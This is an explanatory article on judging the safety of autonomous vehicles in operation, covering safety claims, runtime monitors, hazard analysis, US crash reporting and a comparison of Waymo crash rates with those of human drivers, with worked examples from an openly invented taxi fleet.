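# Assessing the safety of autonomous systems in operation from accident records and detected hazards

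## What it means to assess safety during operation

An autonomous system, such as a driverless taxi, survey drone, unmanned ship or warehouse robot, does its task without a person at the controls. Before it enters service, its maker works out what could go wrong, runs tests and argues that the remaining danger is acceptable. Assessing safety during operation means judging again, while the system is in use, whether that danger is acceptable, using evidence gathered since release. This evidence comes from the accidents the system has had and from components that monitor the system and its surroundings and warn of hazards.

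The need to assess safety during operation is smaller where designers control the surroundings. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, give the example of the Docklands Light Railway in London, where physical controls keep people off the tracks and a signalling system governs the trains. A taxi on a public street has no such protection. McDermid and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that autonomous systems will always stay within the setting their designers intended.

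### The terms, and an invented fleet

A *hazard* is a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to an accident unless something intervenes. An example is a driverless taxi travelling in a freeway lane that a road crew has closed. An *accident* is an event that causes harm, such as the taxi hitting a worker. Anyone who counts accidents has to say which kinds of harm they include, because counting only injury crashes gives a very different total from counting every dented bumper.

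Hazards can accumulate without any accident. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said that three of the cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries caused by its cars entering closed lanes.

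*Risk* combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a method for estimating risk while a system runs, multiplies the two. If a taxi is as likely per mile to kill a pedestrian as to scratch a door, killing a pedestrian carries far more risk.

The table below illustrates the remaining terms with invented figures for an imaginary fleet of driverless taxis that has driven 10 million miles in one city. Only injury crashes count as harm.

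| Operating condition | Miles (millions) | Share of miles | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry days | 7.0 | 70% | 7 | 1.0 |
| Dry nights | 2.5 | 25% | 5 | 2.0 |
| Rain, at any hour | 0.5 | 5% | 3 | 6.0 |
| All | 10.0 | 100% | 15 | 1.5 |

*Exposure* is the amount of operation over which an assessor counts accidents, here 10 million miles; for aircraft or ships it may be hours or missions. Dividing accidents by exposure gives the accident rate, here 1.5 injury crashes per million miles for the whole fleet. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes weather, place and time of day among the limits that can define this domain. The invented taxis may drive in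 the city at any hour, dry or wet, but not in snow. An *operating condition* is a part of the domain, such as dry nights, in which an assessor treats the risk as uniform. The *operational profile* is the share of driving in each condition, here 70, 25 and 5 percent.

Real records rarely come in this form. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov (2025) looked for a real dataset to test a method of this kind. Popov found that accident databases in the United States, Britain and Germany lacked the necessary detail, so Popov, too, used made-up examples.

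A *runtime monitor* is a component that watches the system or its surroundings during operation and raises an alarm when it detects a hazard. One of the taxis might carry a monitor that looks for closed lanes. If the taxi drives past a ramp-closure sign and no alarm sounds, that is a *miss*, or false negative. If the monitor mistakes a stack of cones on the back of a lorry for a closure, and the taxi brakes on an open road, that is a *false alarm*, or false positive.

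### Why a judgement made before release goes out of date

The simplest reason is that the mix of conditions changes. Suppose that in a wet winter the invented fleet does 40 percent of its miles on dry days, 30 percent on dry nights and 30 percent in rain. With the rates in the table, the overall figure becomes 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 6.0 = 2.8 injury crashes per million miles. That is nearly double the old figure, and nothing in any car has changed. A company that had promised fewer than 2 per million would be breaking its promise. Popov makes the same point about single vehicles: a claim that holds for the average of a fleet can fail for the cars that happen to work in the hard conditions, and their passengers bear the extra risk. (Three crashes are a thin basis for the figure of 6.0, a problem for the statistics of rare events.)

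Parts fail as well, sometimes in combinations the designers had ruled out. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes a Boeing 777 that made a series of wild excursions near Perth, Australia, on 1 August 2005. The unit that supplies the autopilot with air and motion data had restarted itself while two of its accelerometers were faulty, but the restart procedure assumed that at most one would be. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs. On the road, conditions and failures can also compound each other. In the simulated car that Hartsell and colleagues built, automatic emergency braking becomes less likely to succeed as rain gets heavier, and it does not work at all if the radar has failed.

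A software update can introduce a fault or fail to fix an old one, and miles driven before the update are evidence about a somewhat different system. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to examine in November 2026 whether the remedy had worked. NHTSA said that most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the new software. This is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence that the fix failed. To tell whether the rate rose or fell, we would need to know how many miles the cars drove, or preferably how many school buses they met, before and after that date. Leaving software unchanged doesn't solve the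 problem either, because the world around it changes, which Rushby calls "software aging".

Components that learn from data make assessment harder because their designers give them examples instead of explicit rules, so there is no full specification to check them against. When such a component receives inputs unlike its training data, its output may be wrong even though every part is working. For example, a network that has learned to recognise pedestrians from pictures of people standing and walking may fail to recognise someone who has fallen in the road.

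People also change the system's safety margins. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) describe this change, which safety researchers call practical drift, using the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway's centre line. To free the runway sooner in good weather, the operator allows slightly larger deviations from the line. When nothing goes wrong, the operator keeps the looser limit and may loosen it further, so the risk rises without showing up in the accident record.

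Researchers therefore disagree about how much freedom to allow during operation. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argue that if all safety work happens before release, engineers must assume the worst case throughout, which makes development at reasonable cost impossible. Adjusting the margins to the situation is an attractive alternative, but Denney and Pai reply to such proposals that trading safety against performance from one situation to the next may be how drift begins. Both positions seem right, and flexible margins seem defensible only where someone measures how they affect the risk.

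### Two kinds of evidence

An accident leaves little doubt that something went wrong, even when its cause is disputed, but accidents are rare and reveal problems late. If the hypothetical fleet took 50 weeks to cover its 10 million miles, it would have had an injury crash about every three weeks, and one in rain about every seventeen. If an update then doubled the rate in rain, those crashes would happen about every eight weeks. It might take many months to distinguish the change from bad luck, and by then several people would have been hurt.

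Alarms are far more frequent than accidents, and they can come before any harm. But a system can fail to raise an alarm when something is wrong, or raise one when nothing is, and Rushby gives an aviation example of each. The missed alarm occurred on 8 February 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, though other tanks held plenty. The computer then controlling the fuel gave the right commands to the pumps, but a fault kept them from getting through. The backup never started because the computers did not indicate that both of them had failed. The false alarm occurred on American Airlines Flight 903 on 12 May 1997, as the pilots of an Airbus A300 fought to recover from a violent upset. The display system registered a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, treated it as implausible and reset itself. The reading was correct, and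 the reset left the pilots without their instruments while they were trying to recover.

A count of alarms is also hard to interpret by itself. It rises when engineers make a monitor more sensitive, even if the danger is unchanged, and it omits any hazard the monitor cannot detect, however often that hazard occurs. Alarms become evidence about accidents only after someone has checked how often they are right and which hazards they miss. The accident record can help with that check, though only slowly.

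### Three time scales

The vehicle assesses its safety over the next few seconds. The EU regulation distinguishes functions that work over milliseconds, such as braking for an emerging hazard, from those that work over seconds, such as choosing a lane or overtaking. On these timescales, the vehicle relies on its sensor readings and the state of its parts, and it can slow down, steer away or come to a safe stop. Hartsell and colleagues put the deadlines of such systems at tens of milliseconds, which leaves little time for calculation. Their risk estimate took 0.3 milliseconds on average, not counting the time the monitors needed.

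A single vehicle cannot detect a pattern across the fleet. Each of the three entries into construction zones near Burlingame could look like an isolated event in one car's records. The operator judges the fleet over days or weeks and can compare such events, because it has the logs, alarms and crashes of every car, along with the miles each has driven and in what weather. It can keep the fleet out of the rain or off the freeway, withdraw an update, or recall the cars. Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November 2026, one over closed freeway lanes and one over places where people direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall, after cars had driven past ramp-closure signs.

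The same equipment can serve both time scales. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design with two onboard monitors, one that checks whether the car meets its behavioural requirements and another that looks for scenes unlike those in development and testing. When the car cannot resolve a problem alone, it alerts a remote control centre, where a person takes over responsibility until the problem is resolved. The car records data whenever a safety measure begins, so an alarm that was needed for only a few seconds can still inform the following week's review.

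A regulator judges a product over months. It can compare companies and take steps no operator will take against itself, such as ordering cars off the road, but it depends largely on what companies must report. Those requirements change, and in 2026 NHTSA asked to renew its incident reporting for automated driving for three years, with requirements cut back to reduce the burden and focus on safety-critical information. The school bus inquiry opened almost a year after the date of the supposed remedy, but regulators can move faster when a hazard is plain. California's freeway ban came days before Waymo's recalls, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, and the state did not wait for an injury to impose it.

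### From periodic reviews to dynamic safety cases

The nuclear and aviation industries have long reassessed the safety of systems in service. Popov describes a periodic safety review as one in which the operator or vendor compares the original safety claim with the evidence collected since the last review. If the evidence contradicts the claim, corrective action follows, sometimes with recertification. Reviews are typically a year or more apart. Popov considers this delay itself a risk for driverless cars, because accidents may happen before the next review examines early signs of danger. The aviation industry also tracks hazards and measures safety performance between reviews, as part of a safety management system.

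Rushby's contribution in 2008 was to move part of the certification itself into operation. Certification rests on an argument, and Rushby proposed writing its steps as theorems of the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which means that if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, the design S meets the requirement R. Once engineers have written the assumptions down, a monitor can check some of them while the system runs. For the Boeing 777, one assumption would have read "at most one accelerometer is faulty". The example also marks the limit of the idea, since Rushby concedes that direct monitoring would not have been feasible there: faulty components are often hard to detect. Other monitors would have to look for unusual behaviour or for breaches of safety limits. Rushby did not want any of this to replace work before release, and expected resistance to the suggestion that certified software might need watching,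 because certified software is not supposed to fail.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed keeping that argument up to date for as long as the system is in service, and gave an example from aviation. The idea has been called a dynamic safety case since then. Denney and Pai later described the new step as connecting safety monitoring to actions that change the argument. They also noted that methods of this kind can show which part of a safety case no longer holds, but not how much the risk has changed.

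Standards bodies and regulators have since adopted the general principle. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), safety assurance continues after launch under ISO/TS 5083:2025, a technical specification for automated driving. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. Manufacturers' duties under these rules include continuous monitoring and reporting of real-world performance, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

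## Set the safety claim, the operating conditions and the hazards to watch

The United Nations rules of June 2026 require an automated vehicle to pose no unreasonable risk and, as UN News reported, to drive at least as well as a competent human. "No unreasonable risk" must be turned into a number before it can be checked against miles and crashes, and the rules leave much of that work to the manufacturer. Japan's representative explained at a March 2026 meeting that the drafts relied more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website for vehicle regulations. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to define a competent and careful driver, provided they explain their choice.

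### A claim that the record could contradict

The company behind the invented taxi fleet might make this full promise: "In the city, by day or night, in dry weather or rain but not snow, taxis running software version 7 have fewer than 2 injury crashes per million miles." Each part makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Without the version number, for instance, the company could dismiss a run of crashes by saying it updated the software last week.

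How soon anyone can test the safety claim depends on which harm it covers. The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles does not prescribe a measure, but guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists fatality rate, injury rate, collision rate and energy of impact as possibilities. The regulation's example of a limit is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the invented fleet would take 400,000 hours to drive its 10 million miles. A fleet at that limit would have an average of 0.04 deaths in that time. A year without a death is therefore almost no evidence for the claim, although a single death would be strong evidence against it. An operator also needs a limit on injury crashes, because they are common enough to test a claim within a year or so.

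The unit of exposure also affects how safe the taxis appear. Counting hours adds exposure while a taxi is stuck in traffic, and counting miles makes a failure to stop for school buses look negligible, because a taxi can drive a long way without meeting one. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a new release. They measure collisions per million miles, split by severity, but for obedience to traffic rules they also allow a success rate per encounter. They give no numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure.

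Software versions create a harder problem. The EU regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, requires a new identification whenever a new version changes what a unit does. Suppose the invented company issues such an update every five weeks. Each version would then drive about a million miles and, at the old average rate, have one or two injury crashes, too few to judge its safety. Waymo also uses data from earlier configurations that "remain behaviorally relevant", as Favarò and colleagues put it. A company should judge which earlier data are still relevant before the new results arrive, so that it can't include old miles only when they support its safety claim.

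### The average and the worst condition

At 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, the invented fleet keeps its promise on average. If the company had promised fewer than 2 in every operating condition, the same record would count against it. The rate in rain is 6.0, and dry nights, at exactly 2.0, just fail as well. The average rate R is

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

where rᵢ is the accident rate in condition i and pᵢ is the share of miles driven in it. If every rᵢ is below the limit, R is below it too, whatever the weather does. The reverse does not follow, because dry days make up 70 percent of the miles and their low rate outweighs the rain. A claim about the average should therefore include the operational profile for which it holds.

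The average better predicts how many people the fleet will hurt in total, while a limit for every condition meets Popov's objection to fleet averages. But that limit is much harder to test. In half a million rainy miles, a fleet with a true rate of 2 injury crashes per million miles would average one such crash, with a 37 percent chance of none and about an 8 percent chance of three or more. So even the invented fleet's three crashes in rain do not establish that its true rate in rain is above 2 per million.

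A single number for all conditions may also be unfair, since human drivers tend to crash more in rain too. The company could instead promise to do no worse than a careful driver in the same conditions. That would require human crash rates for the same streets and weather, but the JRC warns that existing crash data are hard to break down this way and that databases record severity differently.

Neither form of claim covers an event that is unacceptable even when nobody gets hurt. For example, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes near Burlingame, but as far as Waymo knew, this didn't raise any crash rate. Favarò and colleagues argue that a company needs both fleet-wide rates and standards for behaviour in single events, and they report that single events have blocked or restricted deployments. For the invented fleet, sensible claims would be a limit on the average, a looser limit for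 each condition with enough miles to test it, and a short list of things no taxi may do.

### How finely to divide the domain

The EU regulation describes an operational design domain in terms of scenery, environmental conditions, moving objects such as traffic and pedestrians, and operational constraints. Splitting each of these into only three levels gives 3⁴ = 81 operating conditions. If the invented fleet's 10 million miles were spread evenly, each condition would get about 123,000 miles. A fleet exactly at the limit of 2 per million miles would then have nearly a four in five chance of a clean record in any one condition, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the fleet's rate there is below the limit.

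Dividing conditions too coarsely hides risk. "Rain, at any hour" groups drizzle at noon with a downpour at midnight, and if the crashes all happened in downpours, the combined rate of 6.0 per million is too high for drizzle and too low for downpours. Engineers should split a condition where they have a physical reason to expect different risk, such as the loss of braking performance in heavy rain that Hartsell and colleagues built into their simulated car. Location can also be a reason to split a condition. Favarò and colleagues note that two cities may both fall within the permitted range of rainfall but get different amounts of rain. Waymo therefore decides how many miles a release may drive in each city.

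A division into conditions is useful only if the company can assign every mile and every crash to the right one. Suppose the taxis log a mile as rainy when their wipers are on, but the company classifies a crash as rainy when the police report records a wet road. A crash on a wet street after the rain has stopped then counts as a rain crash, although the miles driven at that time count as dry. Misclassifying one of the seven dry-day crashes this way raises the crash rate in rain from 6.0 to 8.0 per million miles. The company can avoid this by labeling miles and crashes by the same rule from the same onboard record, and by discarding any distinction that the record cannot support.

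### From hazards to a list of monitors

Besides a limit on injury crashes, engineers need a hazard analysis to identify what a taxi should look out for. Car makers commonly begin with *hazard analysis and risk assessment*, in which they list how each function could go wrong in each driving situation, then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, uses an airbag to show why the situation matters. Firing without cause is dangerous during ordinary driving, whereas failing to fire matters only in a collision. The number of tables needed to record the analysis grows quickly with the number of situations, functions and hazards.

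Engineers can then draw a *fault tree*, which starts from one hazard and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Suppose a taxi fails to brake for a pedestrian only if its camera and radar both fail, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a given trip. If the failures are independent, both occur on one trip in 100 million. But heavy rain can degrade both sensors at once, and then the two probabilities can't simply be multiplied. The monitoring list from this tree should include rain as well as the health of each sensor.

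Fault trees and similar methods assume that hazards come from technical failures such as stuck valves or corrupted memory, according to Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*. *System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats safety as a problem of control. Its four steps, applied to the invented taxi, run as follows:

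1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them. A loss is an injured road worker, and a hazard is a taxi in a closed lane.
2. Draw the control structure, showing which controllers command which parts and what feedback they get.
3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The command "enter the lane" is unsafe if the lane is closed.
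4. Find out how each unsafe command could come about. Perhaps the camera detects the cones, the map is a day old, and the planning software gives priority to the map.

No part has broken in that last case, so a search for broken parts could easily miss it. The analysis also suggests a monitor that raises an alarm when the camera's lane data doesn't match the map's.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), on a robot for breast screening, describes a common view that STPA finds the causes that older reliability methods find, plus others. The older methods are still useful because STPA produces no probabilities, so it cannot show that a rate stays below 2 per million. An engineer who thinks of the outdated map can also add it to a fault tree. The advantage of STPA is that its third and fourth steps prompt people to think of such cases.

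The monitor and its fallback need the same analysis as the rest of the car. Diemert and Weber criticise earlier work on self-adjusting systems for examining the part that does the job but not the part that adjusts it. The adjusting part could, for example, retune the brakes wrongly for the road. Stopping on a freeway after a false alarm is also an unsafe control action. One of Waymo's twelve criteria covers improper stops, including those near high-speed routes.

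### Monitors in a simulated braking system

Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, applied the method from defining losses to building working monitors, using a simulation of automatic emergency braking. In their model, radar and camera data together give the distance and relative speed of the most important object ahead. The braking controller first warns the driver, then brakes partially in two stages, then fully. It also sends a status signal, from 1 to 3, to a separate speed controller, which should release the throttle when the car is braking.

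One unsafe control action in this system is keeping the throttle on while the brakes are applied. The researchers identified three possible causes and wrote a check for each.

| Possible cause | Check | Monitored part |
|---|---|---|
| The speed controller ignores the status signal | If the status is 1, 2 or 3, the throttle is released | Speed controller |
| The status signal arrives late | The time between messages stays below a set limit | Data bus that carries the messages |
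| The braking controller does not update the status signal | If the car is slowing by more than a set amount, the status is not zero | Braking controller |

They then injected a fault into the status signal. The car braked and accelerated at the same time, and after 4 seconds the gap to the object ahead had shrunk to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. Only the monitor at the braking controller detected the fault. The other monitors found nothing wrong because the speed controller was responding correctly to a wrong signal and the messages were arriving on time.

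In another test, a malicious device flooded the data bus with messages, which delayed the distance and speed readings sent to the braking controller. The network monitor detected the delay first. A monitor at the braking controller later detected that the car had broken the rule that it must be slowing whenever the time to collision is shorter than the time it needs to stop.

The case for placing monitors close to the causes of a hazard is persuasive, because a monitor that measured only the gap would have raised its alarm at 2.4 metres, when the hazard was already present. But Gautham and colleagues say only that the detections came "much earlier" and give no lead time in seconds, so it is unclear whether a car could have used the warning. They also injected faults that their own analysis had predicted. These tests show that the monitors can work as designed, but not how many real hazards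 they would catch or how often they would raise false alarms.

### Measures for developers, operators and authorities

The braking checks use signals the car already has, but often the car cannot measure the quantity that matters. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Safety engineers want to know the probability that the car fails to detect the pedestrian. A car cannot count the people it has not detected, so the experts on the detection software offer substitutes, such as the uncertainty in the software's output and how dark or wet it is outside. Working upwards from possible faults, the same experts add other signals: the camera's temperature, glare from low sun, a plastic bag over the lens, and a regular "heartbeat" message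 whose absence shows that a processor has stopped working.

A coordinator merges the proposals into one log that gives a description, a unit, a range and preferably the uncertainty for each measure. System architects then check whether the vehicle can transmit each measure. If it can't, that information is unavailable during operation. The process comes from a German research project with about 40 institutions, where at first it was often unclear who needed which information. The process does not set the thresholds at which a reading indicates a problem.

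Schubert and colleagues define roles only for development and leave monitoring of whole fleets to future work. An operator makes different decisions from a developer and needs different measures. For deciding whether to keep taxis out of a district, the number of emergency stops per thousand crosswalks, split by district and weather, would be much more useful than the temperature of one camera. Waymo's criteria include fleet-level measures, such as the rate at which cars become stranded and the number of serious safety issues still open.

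An authority needs to compare the harm with a limit. For the crosswalk, it could compare the number of pedestrians injured per million miles with the rate for careful human drivers. It also needs to know where the risk is concentrated. The JRC expects approval authorities to use the manufacturer's estimates to identify the scenarios with the highest remaining risk, and warns that simply adding up the risks can lead to wrong conclusions. These measures should be linked so that an authority worried about injuries at crosswalks can trace those injuries to the operator's emergency stops and then to particular cameras. Safety engineers call a measure that tests a particular claim in a safety case a *safety performance indicator*.

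### Hazards that nobody listed

All of this depends on people having thought of the hazard. Gleirscher notes that a risk model often labels only some of a system's possible states as safe or dangerous. Automation can make the search for hazards more thorough within the boundaries people set. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and has a language model fill each one. This guards against skipping a combination, but the user supplies the list of candidate control actions, and the tool creates no slot for an action missing from it.

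A company can get some idea of how incomplete its hazard list is by tracking how quickly it discovers new hazards, as Waymo does for scenarios with a high potential for injury. If new ones keep turning up at a steady rate, many probably remain. A falling rate is more reassuring, but it would also fall if the cars kept to familiar streets or if fewer people were looking.

A hazard that nobody listed has no monitor of its own. A monitor built for something else may still respond to the hazard's effects, as the monitor at the braking controller did when the data bus was flooded, but by then there is less time to act.

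## Build an accident record that can be used

To check a promise of fewer than 2 injury crashes per million miles, an assessor needs a list of crashes and a count of miles that cover the same cars doing the same driving. An operator can build both from its own logs. Everyone else depends on what regulators collect and operators choose to publish, which usually doesn't include the miles.

### What the record should contain

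A usable record for the invented taxi fleet has one entry per crash, even if several people report it. Each entry contains the first six fields below. The seventh item is a separate table of miles, divided in the same way as the crashes.

| Field | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What hit what, and how each vehicle was moving | A parked taxi that a lorry hits looks like a taxi that ran a red light |
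| Severity | Worst injury, on the scale police use, and the damage | Nobody can compare the crash with a limit on injuries |
| Time and place | Date, hour, coordinates, type of road | Nobody can find human drivers on the same roads |
| Operating condition | Weather, light and road surface, from the onboard record | Crashes in rain disappear into the average |
| Software version | The version running at the time | The effect of an update stays hidden |
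| Who was driving | The automation, a person in the car or a remote operator, just before impact | Test drives with a supervisor mix with driverless trips |
| Exposure | Miles by month, place, condition, version and type of driver | There is no rate, only a count |

### Why a count says little without miles

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted crashes of driverless Waymo cars that were serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police. The three work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that car insurers fund. They found 16 such crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024. On its own, that near tripling looks alarming. But the cars drove 9.1 million miles in 2023 and 40 million in 2024, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles. (With only 16 crashes in the first year, part of the fall may be luck.)

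Crash counts also don't show which company is safest. Teoh and colleagues found 89 crashes of this kind for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, between July 2021 and December 2024. Waymo's count includes crashes with a supervisor on board, and Cruise stopped running driverless cars in October 2023. Zoox may have had the fewest crashes because its cars were the safest or because they drove the least. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage.

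Published miles may not cover all the crashes in the record. Waymo publishes miles only for cars with nobody in the driver's seat, but a person was supervising the car in 25 of its 89 crashes. Dividing all 89 crashes by those miles would give a rate of 1.78 crashes per million miles, rather than the 1.28 given by the 64 driverless crashes.

### The US federal record

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and names 106 companies. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

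A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow-away or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. It must report a lesser crash with property damage by the 15th of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the automated vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved. Reporting requirements are lighter for systems that need a driver's constant supervision (Level 2).

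The definition of a crash is usefully broad. If a taxi brakes for no reason and the driver behind swerves into a lamp post, the taxi's operator must report the crash because the taxi may have helped cause it, even though the taxi touched nothing. The operator may not delay the report until it has verified the facts.

The order leaves out hazards that end without a collision. Waymo's drives into closed freeway lanes, for example, would not appear in this record. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden, according to its notice about renewing the order, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

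Report counts from before and after the 2025 version also can't be compared directly. Companies previously had to report almost any contact, including a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. They no longer have to report a light bump from another car while their own is standing still, unless it hurts someone or meets another reporting condition. Such bumps may have made up a large part of the old record, since the automated vehicle was stationary in 429 of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined. A drop in reports between 2024 and 2026 may therefore reflect only the new rule.

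Older records also need heavy cleaning. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports, which described 977 incidents, partly because Cruise and its owner General Motors each had to report the same crashes. They then excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened under manual driving or were not really crashes. NHTSA has since dropped most double reporting. It also acknowledges on its data page that companies sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as fully automated, and the reverse.

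Redaction is harder to fix. Companies had blacked out part of nearly every written description that Teoh and colleagues read, and had blacked out some entirely. NHTSA replies that the law bars it from releasing trade secrets and personal details, though it limits what companies may claim as confidential and reviews their claims.

The largest gap in the record is mileage. When IIHS and others asked for changes in spring 2026, NHTSA refused to add it. The agency described the order as an early warning of defects, never meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies, and pointed out that it can demand mileage once it opens an investigation. This is reasonable for finding defects, since one crash can expose a fault. But the agency may need a crash rate to recognize that an investigation is needed, and robotaxi operators already log their miles. NHTSA plans to turn the order into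 a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to argue for including mileage.

### California, company data and the gap Popov found

Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report any crash that causes damage, however minor. Its record therefore includes many scrapes that no human driver would report. *AVOID* (2023) combines such sources into an open dataset of automated-vehicle crashes. Anyone merging the California and federal reports has to remove duplicate entries for crashes that appear in both, and the merged record will still lack any mileage data missing from the originals.

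Waymo's own publications fill some of the gap. Waymo (2025) lists, in the notes to its September 2025 release, files that give its miles in each location, its crashes with their federal report numbers, and comparisons with human crash rates. Outsiders can use the numbers to look up the federal report for each crash. However, Waymo decides what to release, and outsiders have no independent count of the miles.

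Even this record can't show how risk varies with conditions. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. The cars may have trouble at night, or they may just drive a larger share of their miles then. Nobody outside the company can tell, because neither Waymo's published miles nor the official figures for human drivers separate day from night.

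The same gap kept Popov from testing the method on real data, since the method requires both miles and accidents for each operating condition. Popov proposes that the manufacturer pool the data from all its cars and share the results with each one. A car that mostly drives in rain could then combine its own share of rainy miles with the fleet's accident rate in rain, which one car's record would be far too short to estimate.

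### Finding a fair human comparison

Crash records for human drivers are incomplete because people don't report every crash. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of US crashes in 2019 were not reported to police, including about a third of those with injuries. If an operator reports every crash and people report half of theirs, a robotaxi that is as safe as a human driver will appear to crash twice as often.

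One way to correct for unreported crashes by human drivers is to add an estimate of them, but this works only if those crashes resemble the minor ones that companies report. Another is to count only severe crashes, such as those that set off an airbag. People seldom hide these, but there are few of them to count. A third is to use insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. However, insurers and researchers often can't get the claims, or can get them only for one period or place.

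Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the record for automated cars. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on it. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the rest. They kept 159 of the 736 crashes, including 79 that they marked only "maybe".

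Driverless Waymo cars didn't use freeways during the study, so the researchers also left freeway crashes and miles out of the human figures. They used police reports from the same urban areas and years. The match is only approximate in places. For instance, the San Francisco urban area includes Oakland, but Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself.

### What the insurance institute found

| City | Driverless Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
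|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. Austin was the exception, but there were too few crashes there to conclude much. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 crashes over the distance Waymo covered in Austin, and Waymo had 2. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48 percent below the human rate.

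The total for human drivers gives each city the weight of its human traffic, although Waymo did most of its driving in Phoenix and little in Los Angeles. Weighting the four human rates by Waymo's miles instead gives

(28.2 × 4.63 + 16.0 × 2.40 + 5.2 × 4.01 + 0.6 × 3.48) / 50.0 ≈ 3.84

crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is still 67 percent lower, so the mix of cities hardly matters here.

The crash rate depends heavily on which crashes are counted. The cleaned federal record contains 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. Counting them all gives 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers confidently judged reportable gives 0.5, about an eighth of the human rate. Teoh and colleagues also included the 39 doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's rate and seems the right choice.

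Their judgement is open to question, because federal records mention police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes they judged not reportable. If that share also applies to driverless Waymo cars, about 49 more crashes should be counted, which would raise the rate to about 2.3 per million. That is still about 44 percent below the human rate, so the conclusion that these cars crashed less often than the average driver still holds, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

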